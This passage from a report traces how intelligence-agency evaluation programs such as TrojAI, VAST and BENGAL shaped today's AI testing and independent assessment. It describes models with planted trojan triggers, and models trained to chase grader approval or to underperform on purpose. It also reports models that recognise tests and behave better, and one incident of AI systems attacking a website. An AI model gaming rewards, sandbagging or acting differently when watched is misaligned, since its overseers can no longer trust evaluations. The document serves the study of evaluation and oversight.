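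Finding contradictions is only part of detecting deception, because honest witnesses often disagree and a careful liar can be consistent. In the Iraq case, a program that only compared the fabricator "Curveball"'s reports with one another might have found nothing wrong.

The three verdicts remained in use after AQUAINT ended. According to the Stanford NLP Group, the next contest in the series adopted them, and they later became standard in tests of language understanding such as SNLI, a 2015 collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Christopher Manning helped organize the 2007 test and later helped create SNLI.

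### Invented cases with a known plot

An open-ended investigation is hard to score when nobody knows the right answer. The Visual Analytics Science and Technology (VAST) Challenge, an annual contest for software that helps people analyze data visually, avoids this problem by using invented cases. *The VAST Challenge* explains that researchers generally lack access to working analysts and their data, so since 2006 the contest has offered realistic synthetic data with known events embedded. *Evaluating Visual Analytics*, by Plaisant, Grinstein and colleagues, reports that entrants in 2007 searched synthetic news articles and supporting files for evidence of illegal and terrorist activity.

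Suppose the organizers invent a plot by three employees of a shipping company to move stolen explosives through a port on May 12. They spread ten clues across 1,000 news stories and add a false lead, an innocent fourth employee who quarrels with the port's manager. An entrant who accuses two of the plotters and the innocent employee has found two thirds of the culprits, and two thirds of the accusations are correct. The organizers can also check the entrant's date and port and count how many of the ten clues the entrant cited. Without a planted plot, judges could only rate how well the entrant had argued.

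Judges cannot rely on correct answers alone, because an entrant might guess the culprits or find them without the software. According to *nSpace and GeoTime*, the judges in 2006 considered the correctness of the answers, the explanation of the process and the description of how the tools had helped.

The answer key contains only what its writers thought of. An entrant may find another reasonable reading of the clues, or notice a pattern the writers left by accident. Entrants also know there is something to find, while a working analyst may be looking at harmless data. If every case has a plot, the contest can't measure how often people would see a threat where none exists. Including some cases without a plot would fix this.

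The contest is linked to AQUAINT through Jean Scholtz, who worked on both the 2007 contest and AQUAINT's 2006 workshop with Navy reservists. The contest has come closer to testing deception than AQUAINT's published tests did. One task from the VAST Challenge (2024) was to identify unreliable news sources, algorithms or analysts.

### TrojAI's hidden triggers

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, planted faults in AI models. These faults, called trojans, are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of adding a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, each labeled as a speed limit sign. The resulting model reads normal stop signs correctly but misreads one with a yellow square, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the fault.

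IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes 19,264 models that the testers trained, about half of which contained trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

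A typical round worked like this:

1. The testers trained clean and trojaned models for one kind of task and divided them into a training set, a test set and a holdout set.
2. NIST published the training set, which the research teams used to build their detectors.
3. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on the test set on machines with no network connection. A team could submit about every 12 hours and saw its scores, but never the models.
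4. The testers also ran detectors on the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned them to the test set.

The last step was necessary because teams can learn about a hidden test from repeated scores. Suppose a team submits 100 detectors that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. On a test set of 144 models, the best of them would score about 88% by luck alone, but probably only around 80% on the holdout set. In the first round, several teams also met the target on the holdout data, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). When the testers examined a 2021 round more closely, they found that detectors often did better on the training set than on the hidden sets, but not much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

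NIST's choice of score caused more trouble. It first used cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Calling a clean model 90% likely to be trojaned scores 2.3, and calling it 99.9% likely scores 6.9.

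Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. In the twelfth round, one team submitted a detector that output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and got the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another of the team's detectors was better at telling trojaned models from clean ones but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. NIST eventually made AUC (area under the curve) the main score. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

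Like TREC's confidence-weighted score, the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs to know how likely it is to be trojaned, which also depends on how common trojans are. If a detector flagged 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct in TrojAI, where about half the models had trojans. On a public website where one in 1,000 models had a trojan, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

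The table shows results for trigger inversion, which works backward from a model to reconstruct its trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the program's most successful approach. Each figure is the best result they list among three groups of researchers.

| Round | Task | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
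| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tasks changed and NIST deliberately gave the teams fewer example models over time, cutting the training set from 1,000 in the first of these rounds to 12 in the last.

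The perfect score on language models is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a narrow test. If half of the 12 models had trojans, a random ranking would separate them perfectly only once in 924 tries. One winning detector also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round. But the models all came from the same version of Meta's Llama 2, and their triggers were fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

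When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on the other rounds' data, many also did much worse on these unfamiliar models, although one team's later detectors generalized better. NIST warned on the leaderboard's website that the scores applied only to the specific dataset and did not measure a detector's general quality.

Another difficulty is that "clean" meant only that the testers had planted nothing in the model. A model can learn a bad shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker may be able to exploit this much like a planted trigger. Detectors sometimes flagged such models, and these flags counted as false alarms under the answer key, though a buyer might well have wanted the warning.

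In its second phase, TrojAI also tested ways of removing trojans. The score, called fidelity, multiplied the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model kept. If a repair reduces the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Because the two are multiplied, a repair that removes the trojan but ruins the model's ordinary accuracy scores poorly. On a leaderboard for language models with entries up to late December 2024, the best score was 0.52.

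### Poisoned sources in BENGAL

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) applies this concern with hidden weaknesses to the language models that analysts might use. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026, managed by Steven Rieber, who also managed CREATE and REASON. It covers three problems:

- **False output:** detecting and reducing unsupported statements without also suppressing reasonable inferences.
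- **Sensitive information:** recognizing when someone is combining harmless facts to derive a secret, and making a model "unlearn" sensitive material.
- **Poisoned sources:** judging the quality of sources, inferring their intentions, and extracting reliable information from biased or incomplete ones.

The work on poisoned sources revisits an aim that AQUAINT listed but apparently never tested, inferring a source's intentions. This requires much more than spotting contradictions, and it will be hard to score unless the testers know who meant to deceive. They could know this in invented cases like VAST's. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the testing partner, and the lead performers are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. IARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

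### Auditing games

Since 2025, AI developers and research institutes have used planted faults to test their investigation methods. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behavior, and others try to find that behavior without knowing what it is.

Anthropic described an early example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The company trained a model to seek high marks from the software that grades responses during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. For instance, the model had learned that the software gave higher marks to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but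 because only one team lacked it, that team's skill or luck could also explain the result.

Anthropic's game used one model with one planted fault, so it could not measure false alarms or show how well the methods would work on other faults. TrojAI could measure both. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to TrojAI's scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty. In its tests, tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help an AI agent complete a whole audit. AQUAINT's workshops with analysts had addressed a similar problem.

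The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game in 2025 with five models, some of which had been trained to underperform on purpose. The investigators could not reliably tell these models from the ordinary ones. A little extra training on a correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Including ordinary models in the game revealed this weakness.

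All these games, like TrojAI, assume that planted faults resemble the ones that matter. Faults that arise by accident in training may leave different traces, so a method that finds every planted fault could still miss them. The games are similar to TrojAI, but that does not prove TrojAI influenced them. Some influence ran in the opposite direction, since Reese and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models with hidden triggers.

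### Public and private test sets

Ordinary test questions also need protection, because language models learn from web text that may include a published benchmark and its answers. A model can then answer from memory a question meant to test reasoning. The intelligence programs mostly avoided this problem by using new or withheld material. TREC's question answering track had new questions every year, ACE asked about events that had not yet happened, and TrojAI kept its test models on NIST's machines. NIST planned to publish the first round's test and holdout models as it prepared the second round, so outsiders could check them once they were no longer needed for scoring.

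One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. If the new problems had been harder, the leading models would probably have done worse too, so memorization is a plausible explanation for at least part of the drop.

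Contamination can also make a benchmark useless. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its reference solutions from memory.

Private questions avoid most of this, which is why Humanity's Last Exam kept some back. But outsiders can't correct a private answer key. Haas and colleagues could remove SimpleQA's faulty questions only because the questions were public. TrojAI's practice of keeping a test private while it is in use and publishing it afterward is a sensible compromise, but it requires a steady supply of new tests.

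NIST could keep test models from TrojAI's teams because it ran the teams' software on its own machines. Test questions are harder to keep from the developer of a commercial language model, because most testers of leading models send them to the developer's servers. Secrecy then depends partly on what the developer has agreed not to record or use.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that has never seen a question may still recognize it as part of a test. In a safety evaluation, the model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Recognizing the test matters less when the test measures ability. ACE's forecasters knew that IARPA was scoring them, but that didn't tell them how the events they were forecasting would turn out.

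*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The model could often tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it would consider the question unprompted or act differently as a result.

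Developers have reported that models sometimes recognize tests without being prompted to. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so many such remarks in early testing that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts, also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

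Counting how often a model says it is being tested probably underestimates how often it recognizes a test, because a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, as it often did in Anthropic's experiment with hints. Comparing transcripts with and without such remarks also doesn't show whether recognizing a test changes behavior, because the scenarios a model recognizes may be the crudest ones, in which it would have behaved well anyway.

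A better experiment keeps the scenario the same but changes how readily the model recognizes it as a test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal activity associated with recognizing tests, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. This is evidence that recognizing tests had improved the model's results, though altering its internal activity can have other effects. Testers can also use records of real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test but have no planted correct answer, so someone has to judge each response.

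Weight analysis, one of TrojAI's methods, looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running the model, so the model cannot recognize that it is being tested. But Reese and colleagues found that the method became much less effective as models grew larger and more complex.

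## Independent testers and the routes into AI evaluation

A system's builders can make their results look better than they are by adjusting the system until it fits the answer key, choosing the score on which it does best, or leaving out a test it failed. The intelligence programs tried to prevent this by assigning the testing to an organization that had not built any of the systems.

### Who held the answers

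NIST was the independent tester at TREC. Its assessors marked the responses only after the teams had submitted them, so no team could tune its system to the assessors' opinions.

No one knows the answers when a forecasting contest starts, because the events haven't happened yet, but the tester still needs to be independent when deciding how the control group works and which outcome counts. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), IARPA gave the job of testing to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Federal rules restrict those centers from competing with private companies for government work, so MITRE had little to gain from any team's success.

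In a November 2022 flyer for REASON, IARPA promised an independent test team before it had named the testers or the researchers. This made it harder for a research team to negotiate an easier test once it had a contract.

These testers were independent of the performers but not of the sponsor. IARPA funded both groups in HFC and had an interest in the program's success. Its summary of HFC reports a 10% gain in accuracy but doesn't mention that little of the gain came directly from the models. That finding came from Benjamin and colleagues, performers who had built one of the systems.

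Separation also has drawbacks. A mistake by the testers affects every team, as when NIST's choice of score led TrojAI's researchers to spend time adjusting probabilities. It also slows communication. HFC's teams sometimes learned about a new data source only hours before they had to use it. Another drawback, which matters more for today's AI models, is that a tester who sees only a system's answers can't check how its developer trains it, monitors it or uses it internally.

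### Developers, competitors and governments as testers

AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. Since GPT-4, it has also supported outside tests, which it describes as a supplement to its own. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to study long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

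In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. It had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide which findings to include.

The timing of outside tests was often a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every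 use of it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing holds whoever does the testing.

Competitors can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests. A rival has the necessary expertise and no reason to protect the other company's model. But it may be tempted to exaggerate faults, or to go easy on a company that will test its models in return.

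The UK and US governments both set up permanent testers in 2023, the UK AI Security Institute and what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The two governments published a joint report on an Anthropic model that November.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes some of the UK institute's later work. In September 2025, the UK institute received an early version of a model and looked for misaligned behavior such as self-preservation. To check its findings, it removed or changed key details of the test scenarios. Outside evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

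The government institutes depend on developers for early access to models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, testers can download the model and run it without permission. CAISI, for example, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. TrojAI was similar in that NIST kept the models on its own machines.

One recent experiment kept questions secret from a developer that also kept its model secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini:

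1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run the test.
2. The hardware gave both of them proof that the machine was running that code and nothing else.
3. AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights went into a sealed part of one of Google's computers.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

AVERI tested Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. This arrangement is closer to the intelligence programs' separation of tester and builder than most current tests are. But AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

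### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) states that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

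METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence METR had for one such review: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Once inside the company, METR's staff could examine its data themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied records of computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

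In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though with considerable uncertainty. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. At TREC, by contrast, NIST published the questions, the accepted answers and the teams' scores, so outsiders such as Lin could find faults in the method.

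OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms from the assessors' side.

| Assessor | Size or length | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
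| METR at Anthropic | Equal to about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must confirm statements that rest only on talks with employees |
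| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | No results on models OpenAI uses only internally, and possible redactions |

Apollo will check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors. But he argues that the program falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable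 to an employee's.

The rules on talking to staff drew particular criticism. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and Apollo's assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

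The restriction on Transluce may matter even more. Apollo argues that serious risks can appear while a company is using a model internally. If so, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about some of the models where those risks could begin. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on them, but outsiders would have to trust the committee. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

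The four assessors' purposes aren't equally independent of OpenAI. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. METR's role is closer to an outside investigation. It will examine OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities for examining it.

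These arrangements nearly reverse the balance of power in an IARPA program. IARPA paid the performers, set the targets and could end a contract if a team missed them. An AI developer controls the assessors' access, and neither company's published terms give an assessor the power to stop a model's training or release. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, whereas an IARPA test team wrote its own. OpenAI's principles, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers, but it can also postpone the release of unfavorable findings.

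In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors normally check a company's statements against a standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. ACE avoided this problem because any two people could agree on whether a forecast event had happened. Until safety tests have outcomes that clear, readers need to see the evidence as well as the assessor's verdict, and redactions remove much of that evidence.

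### How methods travelled

The best-documented route runs from TREC's question answering track to its current track on retrieval-augmented generation. Because NIST had published its instructions for marking nuggets, Pradeep and colleagues could quote and adapt them two decades later. They explain that reusing the old method let them rely on earlier findings about it without retesting them. This saves a lot of work, but only for the parts of the method that language models haven't replaced, because earlier evidence about how often two assessors agree doesn't show how reliably a model does the same job.

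People and institutions mattered too. Jimmy Lin worked on nugget marking before and after language models arrived. NIST's staff selected the 301 questions for the 2024 track and supplied the human marks. Because NIST had run TREC every year since 1992, the track's designers did not have to recruit and train assessors from scratch.

Philip Tetlock is the main link between ACE and AI evaluation. He later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. ForecastBench uses superforecasters as a human standard but lacks the live control group that ACE had.

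Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the winning team, provides another route into AI evaluation. It joined the test teams for HFC and CREATE, which brought in experienced forecasters but also meant that an offshoot of a past winner was helping to judge later research teams. The company now criticizes ForecastBench partly for leaving out features of the ACE tournament.

Jason Matheny, who managed ACE in its first years, later directed IARPA. He founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 and became president of the research organization RAND in 2022. RAND's biography of him lists the IARPA and CSET posts.

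CSET launched a public forecasting platform called Foretell in 2020, using software from Cultivate Labs, another member of HFC's test team. A University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security later took over the platform and renamed it INFER. RAND then took it over, and it is now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute lists it as one of four platforms that supply ForecastBench's market questions.

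This links ACE to a current AI benchmark, but only weakly. Matheny led both CSET and RAND, but that doesn't show that he arranged the transfer or influenced ForecastBench. The platform supplies some of the benchmark's questions and none of its scoring. Funding may be as important a connection as people. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main founding funder and also paid for ForecastBench, so a private charity supported work that built on a program the intelligence community had started.

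NIST hosts both TREC and CAISI, but this is even weaker evidence. NIST has thousands of employees, and TREC's organizers work in an information retrieval group separate from CAISI. A shared employer makes it easier for CAISI's staff to ask how NIST ran earlier tests, but it doesn't establish that they did. A citation to TREC in CAISI's test designs, or a TREC organizer on CAISI's staff, would be better evidence.

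The idea of embedded assessors seems to have come from outside intelligence community research. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases many of its recommendations on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Both share with IARPA's programs the idea that someone other than the builder should do the checking, but that idea is far too common to be evidence of influence.

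### Why other methods did not travel

Restricted data is an obvious explanation, and some of the material was restricted. NIST's *AQUAINT Relationship Pilot 2004* (2004) lists the instructions, answers, nuggets and judged results for six sets of responses, all protected by a password. Researchers outside the program could not download the files and repeat the test. But TREC ran a public version of the task the next year, so the password did not stop the method from spreading. Any claim that the restriction also discouraged later researchers would be an inference.

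Unpublished results probably did more damage. The main documents comparing ACE's forecasters with intelligence analysts are classified, which left outsiders arguing over a newspaper column and partial figures. ODNI has never released its rating scale for Directive 203, but it did publish the nine standards, which Blasch and colleagues turned into a checklist for AI systems. They needed to see the standards to adapt them, though one case can't prove that publication made the difference.

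Timing may also have mattered. IARPA closed CREATE in February 2020 and HFC three months later, more than two years before ChatGPT gave many more people a reason to test the reasoning of language models. A program still running then could have used its control group or raters to test the new models. This explanation is plausible, but only the dates support it. It also doesn't work well for AQUAINT's workshops, because their designers published detailed descriptions that remained available long after the program ended.

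Those descriptions may not have reached the people who design AI trials. The workshops' organizers wrote mostly for specialists in information retrieval, and the recent guidelines for AI trials draw on other fields and don't cite the workshops. Citations are fairly good evidence of which traditions the designers drew on, but they can't show that the designers had never heard of the workshops, or that they would have changed anything if they had.

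The cost of human assessors is the best-supported explanation, at least for TREC. Assessors in TREC-9 read more than 200,000 responses, which would take more than 800 hours at only 15 seconds each. In 2024, NIST could mark fewer than a third of the submissions, and the track's designers turned to language models largely to save this labor. Nobody has published comparable figures for rating arguments or testing analysts with different tools, so the role of cost in those methods is an inference, though a reasonable one, since three to six raters per report would cost far more than an automatic score.

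Cost doesn't explain everything, because some current evaluators have plenty of money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even adjusted for inflation, that is more than ARDA expected to spend on the whole second phase of AQUAINT. METR could afford human assessors for many kinds of test. It may prefer other methods because they suit its questions better, and some of the programs' methods may have disappeared for the same reason. For example, rotating analysts through four search tools is a good way to choose a tool, but it can't reveal whether a model is hiding its intentions.

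### IARPA in 2025 and 2026

IARPA still funds tests of AI, but its recent work concentrates on models' weaknesses. TrojAI's final report appeared in 2026, and BENGAL began the same year. BENGAL's testing partner, Los Alamos National Laboratory, also funded one of the early laboratory studies of uplift. Los Alamos therefore links intelligence research to safety evaluation, adding to the older links through Tetlock and Matheny.

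In August 2025, ODNI, IARPA's parent organization, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40%. IARPA does not publish its budget, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the cuts affected its research. REASON is the program most relevant to judging arguments written by AI, but IARPA does not appear to have published the program's test problems, how closely its raters agreed, or any team's scores. Unless these are published, developers who want to grade a model's reasoning will have to solve the same measurement problems without them.
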